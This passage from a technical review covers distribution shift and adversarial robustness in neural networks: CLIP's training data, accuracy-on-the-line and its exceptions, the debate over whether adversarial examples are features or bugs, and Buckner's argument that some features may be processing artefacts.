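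They then tried to reproduce the robustness with almost no language. They took a network that had learned from 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then trained it on labels they made by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Varying the test-time texts in over a hundred ways gave no robustness gain beyond what lower accuracy would produce, and networks trained on ImageNet with similar loss functions gained little or nothing. Earlier work had already found that changing the number of images from a fixed source moves models along the line, so the remaining candidate explanation was the source of the images.

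This argument by elimination doesn't identify what was special about CLIP's training images. They may have included close matches to the supposedly unfamiliar test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that CLIP correctly labelled 35% of test sketches that had no close counterpart in its training data, but up to 69% of those with near copies. They therefore removed 8.3 million images from a training set of about 201 million, so that no remaining image was closer to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The ImageNet line predicted about 14%, so similarity to individual test images explained little of the gain.

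However, this removed only the closest matches. It might remove a sketch of a dog but leave sketches of cats, from which CLIP could learn what sketches look like. In a follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of a similarly pruned training set still consisted of sketches, paintings and other renditions. They trained a classifier to separate renditions from photographs, cleaned the test sets in the same way, and trained CLIP on collections of 57 million images.

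| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Most of CLIP's success with sketches evidently came from training on renditions, but variety among photographs also helped. The network trained only on photographs matched CLIP's effective robustness on unusual photographs, and networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer training renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

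These experiments are strong evidence that training data determine much of a network's robustness. They don't show that features are unimportant, because data can only affect a network's answers through what the network learns. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Madan (2024) argues that varied data help by producing internal representations that stay stable when conditions change.

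### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues reported clear exceptions to the straight line. In one dataset, models must detect whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted test uses images from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models that scored 95% on the ordinary test scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images. When the researchers added independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, the R² of the linear fit was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

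Their theory suggests one reason. In a simple setting with two classes and many dimensions, they proved that linear classifiers stay close to a line if the classes shift in a random direction independent of the classifiers. If someone chooses the direction after studying the classifiers, as in an adversarial attack, the classifiers can move away from the line.

A shortcut can even reverse the ranking of two networks. In the foggy version of the worked example, network A scored 100% on the ordinary test and network B scored 90%, so anyone choosing by that test would have picked A. If the fog remains but the background agrees with the label only half the time, A falls to 50% while B stays at 90%.

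Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that when noisy data is combined with irrelevant features, higher accuracy on ordinary data can go with lower accuracy on shifted data across many models. Shortcuts can have the same effect when models learn them instead of more complex but reliable features.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that so many benchmarks show a rising line because of how the benchmarks are built. Many contain no shift that makes a shortcut harmful, so a network that relies on shortcuts loses no accuracy. On this view, the tight lines partly reflect researchers' choice of test sets and are poor evidence that shortcuts are rare.

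Averages can also hide groups of images within a single test set on which the generally better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find these groups. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the method compares thousands of models and looks for images in the new setting that the models with the best ordinary scores get wrong. The researchers separated out images that were hard to classify in general. In one example from MIT, chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall were worse for patients with pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity.

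OODSelect is designed to find failures, so its results don't show how often a hospital would see the kinds of patients it selects. But the chest X-ray groups are medically recognisable, and a rising average doesn't show that a network works well for a clinic that treats mainly those patients.

### Dividing a fall in accuracy

A line describes how much accuracy many models lose, but doesn't explain why a particular model loses it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky's *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* considers a model that uses demographic details to predict whether people have jobs. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people the model tends to misclassify, which is a change in P(x). Or similar people may have different chances of employment in the two states, which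 is a change in P(y | x).

To separate these, the method compares the states on a shared population of the kinds of people common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of a given kind of person in the two states, the shared population gives that kind a weight proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The weight is small if the kind is rare in either state. In practice, a second classifier predicts which state each person comes from, and people get more weight when the prediction is less certain.

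Suppose there are only two groups, with invented figures that match the real totals:

| | Share of West Virginia | Share of Maryland | Error in West Virginia | Error in Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 75% | 25% | 28% | 33% |
| Group 2 | 25% | 75% | 36% | 41% |

The formula gives each group half of the shared population. We can then go from one state to the other in three steps:

1. Keep West Virginia's error rates but move to the shared population. The error rises from 30% to 32%.
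2. Keep the shared population but switch to Maryland's error rates. The error rises to 37%.
3. Keep Maryland's error rates and move to Maryland's population. The error rises to 39%.

The changed population accounts for 2 + 2 = 4 points, and the changed relation between people's details and employment accounts for 5. If the first step is the largest, engineers can retrain on the West Virginia data, giving more weight to people who resemble Maryland's population. If the second is large, they need new labels from Maryland or extra variables that explain the difference. If the third is large, they need data on people who were rare in West Virginia.

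The split requires labelled examples from the new setting, though fewer than training a new model would take. The two populations must also overlap, because nobody can compare error rates for a kind of person who appears in only one state. The method attributes errors on such people to changed inputs, even if the relation between inputs and labels also differs for them. The shared population can be defined in other ways, but Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions weren't very sensitive to the choice.

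The answer also depends on what counts as the input. If the model never received people's level of education, a difference in education between the states could look like a changed relation between inputs and labels. With images, analysts can apply the split to a network's features instead of the pixels. A shortcut that stops predicting the label then appears as a changed relation, as the background cue did in the worked example. The same failure can therefore count as changed inputs or as a brittle feature, depending on whether analysts describe it in terms of pixels or features.

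The split is also an average, so it can hide the patients OODSelect finds. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the approach to subgroups. Its method, SHIFT, tests whether changed inputs or a changed relation between inputs and outcomes has caused a large drop in performance in any subgroup, then searches for the variables responsible. An expert must decide beforehand how large a subgroup and its drop must be to matter.

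### Probable and improbable text

Language models offer a more direct test of the role of data statistics, because their basic training task is to predict the next piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that this training should make models do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. One such task was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so the same rule works however probable the answer is. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable.

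This isn't concept shift, because the same rule gives the correct answer in both cases. The statistics of text only partly explain the failure, since a program that applied the rule reliably would decode both kinds of message equally well. A message's probability matters because the model decodes unreliably and tends to err towards likely text.

The same researchers tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems at length before it answers, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It handled rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first, much better than earlier models did. Training for reasoning had made o1 more accurate on both probable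 and improbable answers, but o1 was still less accurate on the improbable ones.

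## Do adversarial errors come from real patterns in the data?

GPT-4's and o1's errors on the cipher followed the statistics of their training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial errors also come from patterns in the data. The alteration that makes a network label a panda "gibbon" looks like random static, but they argued that it contains patterns that people cannot perceive and that predict labels on ordinary images. Researchers had mostly treated such errors as accidents, caused by the huge number of pixels in an image or by chance quirks of the training examples.

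If the errors are accidents, better training could remove them without lowering accuracy, but if they come from real patterns, a network that stops using those patterns loses evidence that helped it on the ordinary test. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several replies to Ilyas and colleagues, along with the team's answers, and researchers are still testing the claim that the errors come from real patterns.

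### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Suppose a task has two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some positive number ρ, if

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ

over the training distribution. In other words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful if

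average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ

where δ can be any allowed alteration, such as any change below a certain size. For a useful but non-robust feature, this second average is below zero, so the worst alterations make the feature point to the wrong class.

For example, suppose every image has an obvious cue equal to +1 or −1 and a faint cue equal to +0.05 or −0.05, and both always match the label's sign. The first feature is the obvious cue, and the second is 20 times the faint cue. The average of y·f(x) is 1 for both features, so they are equally useful. If each cue can be altered by up to 0.1, the first average can fall only to 0.9, but the second can fall to 20 × (0.05 − 0.1) = −1. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor the first feature.

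Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple task in which the data in each class follow a bell curve in many dimensions. The best classifier weights each cue by how much it differs between the classes relative to its natural variation, so a faint but steady cue can count as much as an obvious one. People judge an alteration by its visible size, and in this setting the vulnerability comes from the mismatch between these two measures of distance.

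Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out a weakness in the definition of non-robust features. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. We could construct one by adding a rule that reverses the robust feature whenever the pixels contain a pattern that no camera would produce. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features by this definition, and only experiments can show whether networks learn any that matter. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, divides such features into kinds, one of which combines a robust feature with a useless one.

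### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The best-known experiment tests whether adversarial alterations contain anything that helps to classify ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a new class for each training image. In one version the choice is random. In the other, each class moves to the next one in the list, so every cat becomes a "deer".
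3. Alter each image slightly to make the network assign it the new class. The changes to all 3,072 colour values, squared and added up, may have a square root of at most 0.5. Spread evenly, that is about 0.009 per value on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Train a second network from scratch on the altered images with their new labels.
5. Test the second network on ordinary images with correct labels.

The second network's training set looks to a person like the original images with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet images grouped into nine broad classes.

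| Training images for the second network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The shifted labels provide the stronger test because a network that had learned to recognise the visible animals would call every test cat a "deer" and score zero. A score of 43.7% therefore suggests that the alterations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new classes.

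*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed why the random labels are weaker evidence. These labels are unrelated to the visible content at first, but altering an image towards "deer" can make it look very slightly more like a deer. A network can learn from this faint but consistent hint, which comes from a robust feature. Goh trained a simple classifier on only ten features taken from another simple classifier that was robust. When trained on the randomly labelled images, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test, and a more complex classifier might have learned more from the features. When trained on the shifted labels, it scored only 6.8%, worse than guessing, so Goh found no sign that robust features explained that result.

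The basic finding has held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random version on five sets of small medical images. The second network beat guessing on all five, and on one it scored 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. Goh's objection applies here too, since robust hints may account for part of these scores.

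### Is the second network copying the first?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered a different explanation for the second network's success. The labels used to train it came from a trained network, so they carried information about that network. Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation, and Wallace showed that it can work even if every label is wrong and the images are unaltered.

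Wallace trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 until it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test set. He then ran it on the 50,000 training images, kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the original test set. In another experiment, a network that recognised handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels scored 91.0% on real digits.

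In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), the original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, accepted that the second network recovers features from the first, but argued that this restates their own hypothesis. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass "frog". A new network can learn the same association from that mistake, and it helps on the test only because frog images really do tend to have green backgrounds. If the first network's features were useless on new images, copying them would not produce an accurate classifier.

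That answer addresses whether the features are useful, but Wallace's experiments still limit what we can infer. The second network's score shows that the first network had learned useful features, but not that a network trained differently would have found the same ones.

### Removing non-robust features from the images

In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues instead try to build a "robust" dataset, in which only robust features predict the label. They start with a network that has had adversarial training, which means that at each step the researchers search for the most damaging allowed alterations and train the network on the altered images.

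The team treated the activity in the robust network's second-to-last layer as the features that the network uses. For each training image x, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity as x. They then labeled the adjusted image with x's label. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so any feature that the robust network ignored should not have helped predict the label in the new dataset. For comparison, they built a "non-robust" dataset in the same way from an ordinary network.

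They then trained new networks on both datasets without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and under attacks of two sizes, measured in the same way as the 0.5 above.

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
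| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images made an ordinarily trained network considerably harder to fool, and this also worked when its architecture differed from that of the network used to build the dataset. Ordinary training therefore can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability. But under the larger attack, training on the robust dataset gave less than a third of the accuracy that adversarial training did. Later researchers disagree about why this gap exists.

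### Errors that belong to one network

Nakkiran agreed that standard attacks exploit useful features, but tried to show that attacks can also succeed without them. He trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and searched for image changes that moved the attacked network towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten on the correct class. A pattern that really predicted the wrong class should have affected all the networks, so the search avoided such patterns.

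The resulting examples still fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but they hardly affected newly trained networks. When no colour value could change by more than 8/255, standard adversarial examples transferred to a new network 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Nakkiran's. When the total size of the alteration was limited instead, the rates were 82.5% and 1.7%.

Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with his examples:

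| Alterations in the training images | Score with the true labels | Score with the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit per value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per value | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on total size | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total size | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network that learned from the visible content would call cats "deer" and so score well against the shifted labels. Networks trained on Nakkiran's alterations mostly did this and learned almost nothing about the true classes. Networks trained on standard alterations did learn something about the true classes, but when the limit applied to each value separately, the visible content still influenced them more than the alterations did. The type of attack used to build the training set evidently affects how strongly a network relies on non-robust features.

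Nakkiran also built a task that has no non-robust features, on any reasonable definition that depends only on the data. Every image is all black or all white apart from slight random noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can tell the images apart even when every pixel changes by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Pixel changes of only 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, but it became fragile while memorising the wrong labels, which forced it to give different answers to nearly identical images.

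Engstrom and colleagues conceded that adversarial errors can arise in this way. They said they had never meant to claim that the errors cannot be bugs or that the dataset is their only cause, and they noted that some architectures might not learn the non-robust features in a dataset. They still maintained that fixing bugs will not remove all adversarial errors, because some come from features that generalise well. This claim is more modest than the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, but the shifted-label results support it.

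### Transfer as evidence

Ilyas and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. To test this, they trained five architectures on the shifted-label images they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend, as Engstrom and colleagues reported, because they don't transfer and training on them doesn't teach a network to classify ordinary images.

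However, two networks can also react alike because they have similar designs or training, regardless of the patterns in the data. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related networks, such as smaller and larger versions of one architecture. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), transfer was weak among ordinary networks but stronger among adversarially trained ones, even across architectures.

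That last result would be surprising if all transfer came from non-robust features, since adversarial training discourages networks from using them. *Defense That Attacks* suggests that adversarially trained networks rely on the same parts of objects, so disrupting those parts affects many networks. The evidence is maps of influential pixels, and Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment showed that such maps can mislead. But if the suggestion is right, an adversarial example may transfer because it changes a robust feature.

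Adversarial errors can also transfer between networks that work differently internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows mathematically that if two networks compute the same function, every alteration of the input affects their outputs equally, even if their internal representations differ. Some researchers still look for an internal cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes transfer to similar overlaps between the directions in which networks store features.

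### Non-robust features under other training methods

If non-robust features are real patterns in the data, we might expect them to be useful however a network is trained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ordinary training on labels and three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove added noise.

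Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust datasets using Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, then trained networks on them with each of the four methods. They fitted a last layer with labels so that the networks could classify images. They then divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached after training on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Ilyas and colleagues had found the two datasets about equally useful under ordinary training.

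The comparison favours the robust dataset. Li and colleagues could alter the robust images without limit, so visible features of the labelled class appear in them. They kept alterations to the non-robust images below a total size of 0.5, so those images still look like randomly chosen pictures with unrelated labels. A network that learns by filling in patches gains very little from reproducing an almost invisible pattern, so it may ignore the pattern even if the pattern predicts labels well.

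Li and colleagues' other results are harder to explain in this way. They made non-robust images from a network trained by contrastive learning. Another contrastive network trained on one version of these images scored 60.0% on CIFAR-10, but an ordinary network trained on them scored only 18.7%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

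"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. This stretches the usual meaning of "shortcut", because these features still predict labels on new images from the same source. A pattern can be real even if it is useful only to a network that learns from labels. The study does show that the data alone do not determine which non-robust features a network learns.

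### Separating data features from blind spots

Both sides of the 2019 exchange accepted that some adversarial errors come from useful features and others from faults in one trained network. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is by comparing the attacked network with four others that have the same architecture and training but different random starting weights.

They average the four networks' outputs for the original image and for the altered one, and measure the difference between these averages with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. The score is

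distance between the outputs for the original and altered image ÷ average distance for ordinary images of the two classes

Suppose an alteration makes the attacked network call a cat a "dog". If the other four networks' outputs barely change, the score is near 0, and the error is specific to the attacked network. If their outputs change as much as they do between a real cat and a real dog, the score is about 1, and Crawford and colleagues infer that the alteration changed a feature of the data.

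The next table shows the share of successful attacks that fall below each of three possible cut-offs for a blind spot, and how that share changes with the size of the alteration. The attacks are on an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

| Largest change per value | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
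| Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

With the smallest alterations, most attacks fail, and between a quarter and two thirds of the successful ones exploit blind spots, depending on the cut-off. At 8/255, a common limit in this research, almost none do. Exploiting a blind spot often takes less alteration than exploiting a data feature, but a standard attack uses data features once the limit is large enough to let it change them. This helps to reconcile Nakkiran with Ilyas and colleagues, since blind spots are plentiful but a standard attack of the usual size rarely depends on them.

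Two further tests suggest that the score measures a real difference. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to adversarial images. Standard examples kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of examples made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label. The researchers also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 1/255, it cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.01 from 23.1% to 0.5%. The alteration needed to change data features stayed at about 0.013 per value, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. A training method can evidently remove many blind spots without making a network's features more robust.

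The measure assumes that networks with different random starts learn nearly the same features from the data. Crawford and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when results vary a lot between training runs, and they see the two kinds of error as ends of a continuous scale. Li and colleagues' results reveal another problem, which is that the four comparison networks share the attacked network's architecture and training method, so they would also share any error the method produces. A high score shows that an error isn't peculiar to one set of weights, but the cause could still be a combination of the data and the method.

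### Why robust datasets give little robustness

Two studies, one by Li and colleagues and one by Crawford and colleagues, found that robust datasets protect networks less well than the original experiment suggested. Li and colleagues tested networks with AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. When the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, a network trained in the ordinary way on a robust dataset got only about 12% of images right. Networks trained on robust data without labels did even worse, getting 0.2% right when trained with contrastive learning and 2.7% when trained to fill in missing patches.

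Crawford and colleagues compared ordinary training on a robust dataset with adversarial training on the original images. Against attacks that could change each value in an image by up to 3/255, ordinary training scored 42.2% and adversarial training 83.2%. When the limit was 8/255, the scores fell to 2.0% and 61.6%. These attacks can be much larger than the ones in the original experiment, because changing every value by 8/255 gives a total change of about 1.7, more than three times the earlier limit of 0.5.

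Li and colleagues suggested that the data is only one source of vulnerability. In their view, a robust dataset may address the features but leaves weaknesses in the model that only a method such as adversarial training can correct. If these weaknesses were blind spots of individual networks, most successful attacks on a network trained on the robust dataset should score low on Crawford and colleagues' measure.

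Crawford and colleagues found the opposite at 8/255, where only 1.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.01 and 9.6% below 0.10. They concluded that the network had relearned non-robust features from the supposedly robust images. To check this, they used the network to build another robust dataset. The new images mostly resembled the random pictures they had started from rather than the classes in their labels, as also happens with an ordinary network.

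They suggest this is because robust features are partly made up of useful non-robust ones. An image that contains the robust feature then also contains its fragile components, and ordinary training can use those instead. This explanation fits the scores at 8/255 better than blind spots do. At 3/255 the evidence is more mixed, because up to 40.3% of successful attacks fall below the loosest cut-off.

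The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because both suggest that cleaning the images without changing the training method will probably give little protection against larger attacks. Li and colleagues want training methods that correct the model as well as the data, and Crawford and colleagues argue that a dataset cannot determine which features a network will use.

### Adversarial errors and natural errors

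An adversarial error shows that a damaging alteration exists, but not how often similar ones will occur in use. In another reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that adversarial errors are the worst case of a broader problem, networks' reliance on shortcuts. They pointed to networks trained and tested on ImageNet photographs with everything but the finest detail removed. These images look plain grey to people, but the networks classified about 50% of them correctly. This is in some ways better evidence of useful patterns that people can't see than the shifted-label experiment, because no other network had altered the images or chosen their labels.

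Hendrycks and Gilmer also warned against treating resistance to small alterations as robustness in general. Adversarial training helps against fine-grained noise, but in one test it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Unlike fine-grained noise, fog changes light and contrast over broad areas. Hendrycks and Gilmer suggested that adversarial training makes networks switch to different shortcuts instead of stopping them from using shortcuts. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small alterations are only a tiny part of what networks need to withstand.

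The result for adversarial training is more favourable on the medical images. Mouton and colleagues tested networks on images with blurring, noise, compression and contrast changes, and averaged the results.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST, unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
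| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarially trained networks did better on the corrupted images in four of the five datasets, so reliance on non-robust features probably contributes to errors that nobody deliberately caused. But all the corruptions were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues did not test images from another hospital. They also did not try the simpler remedy of adding similar corruptions to the ordinary training images.

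In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in unaltered photographs. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet images. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140. Zhang and colleagues argue that non-robust features misled the ordinary network on those 2,140 images. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right.

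Some of this would happen even without misleading features. Any two networks disagree on some images, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often two ordinary networks do. An image that a network narrowly misclassifies may also be classified correctly after almost any small change. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the group and added 873 others.

The fine detail also did not mislead the network on its own. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted it from these images into images that both networks had classified correctly, the ordinary network gave the original wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. When they repeated the comparison with other architectures, the groups of failing images typically overlapped by less than 15% (the images in both groups divided by those in either). The photographs that mislead one network are therefore a poor guide to which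 ones will mislead another.

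## Could the patterns behind the errors be processing artefacts?

Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial errors to patterns in the data, and Nakkiran showed that some come from faults in a single network. In 2020 Buckner argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that some of the patterns may instead be artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument or processing method interacts with what it measures. A lens flare, for example, carries information about the scene because its position in a photograph depends on where the light was, but its shape and colour depend just as much on the lens.

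### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some features that people cannot make out help networks to label ordinary images correctly.
2. Success at predicting labels does not show that a pattern exists apart from the network's processing.
3. Artefacts can predict things too, and they mislead people who do not know how they arise.
4. Until researchers know where the inscrutable features come from, they should therefore neither trust them nor discard them.

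The first premise relies on the experiments in which networks learned from images that looked mislabelled. The shifted-label version supports it fairly well, but Buckner also wrongly equates "non-robust" with "inscrutable to people". An attack with a total limit of 0.5 could change one colour value of one pixel by half the full scale, so a feature that depended on a single speck could be non-robust even though anyone could see it.

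The second premise matters most, because engineers normally check a feature by testing it on held-out data. Buckner's preprint describes a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. The aura occurred nowhere else during that stay, so it was a perfect sign of being in the forest without being part of it. More rides would only have confirmed its accuracy, because the same brain was processing the same light each time. Held-out images likewise pass through the same network as the training images, so an artefact that predicts labels on one set should also predict them on the other.

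The Doppler effect illustrates the third premise. People who don't know about it may conclude that a train's horn changes pitch as the train passes. Weather forecasters understand the effect and use the same kind of shift to estimate speeds.

Buckner concludes by warning against discarding inscrutable features, because some may be valuable. The example is protein folding, where AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Later work suggested that networks may succeed at this task by detecting complex patterns spread along the whole protein chain. Buckner speculates that these patterns resemble non-robust features. If they do, a rule against using such features would make predictions less accurate.

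This argument supports caution but doesn't show that any particular feature is an artefact. A scientist can follow the advice by postponing judgement about a pattern, but an engineer who has to release a classifier must either leave the non-robust features in or train against them. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, training against them lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points.

### Green, grue and the features people notice

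One simple policy would be to trust only the features that people find natural. Buckner connects this idea with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the puzzle, something is "grue" if it is green before a certain time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two claims predict different colours after t.

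We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. If we start with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before t, green after it), "green" has to be defined using a time, as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits of classifying things, perhaps by historical accident. Waterbirds without its 240 conflicting images poses the same problem in practice, because "name the bird" and "name the background" both fit every training label.

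The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that we have the preference because evolution shaped our senses to respond to features that helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust the features that strike us as natural. By this standard, non-robust features are unnatural, since an attack can change them without people noticing.

However, Quine's reply supports trusting the patterns we notice, and it doesn't follow that we should distrust all others. He expected mature sciences to gradually replace everyday similarity with whatever features made their theories successful. People were under little evolutionary pressure to predict how proteins fold, so our failure to see a pattern there is little evidence about whether it is an artefact.

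### An overshoot that never goes away

Buckner's most precise example is the Gibbs phenomenon, which comes from the mathematics of signals. A Fourier series rebuilds a signal by adding up sine waves of different frequencies. Take a square wave that jumps from −1 to +1 at x = 0, stays at +1 until x = π, drops back to −1 and then repeats. The sum of its first n waves is

Sₙ(x) = (4/π) × [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + … + (sin (2n − 1)x)/(2n − 1)]

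As n grows, the sum approaches the square wave at every point away from the jumps. Just after the jump at x = 0, though, it always rises too high. The slope of Sₙ is 2 sin(2nx) / (π sin x), which first reaches zero at x = π/(2n), so the first peak is there. The height of that peak tends to

(2/π) × ∫₀^π (sin t)/t dt ≈ 1.179

The correct value is 1 and the jump is 2 high, so the overshoot tends to 0.179/2, or about 9% of the jump.

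| Number of waves | Distance from jump to peak, as a share of the flat stretch | Height of peak | Overshoot, as a share of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.273 | 13.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.182 | 9.1% |
| 25 | 2% | 1.179 | 9.0% |
| 125 | 0.4% | 1.179 | 8.9% |

Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot depends on both the method and the jump in the signal. The square wave itself never exceeds 1, and a smooth signal rebuilt in the same way has no lasting overshoot.

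The peak is still informative. Someone who knows n can find the jump exactly by subtracting π/(2n) from the peak's position, but would overestimate the signal's height by about 18% if they read it from the peak. Buckner imagines both uses in recordings of the heart's electrical activity, where the overshoot might help to distinguish the phases of a heartbeat but could lead to serious mistakes if someone used it to set a pacemaker's voltage.

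### Checkerboards in generated images

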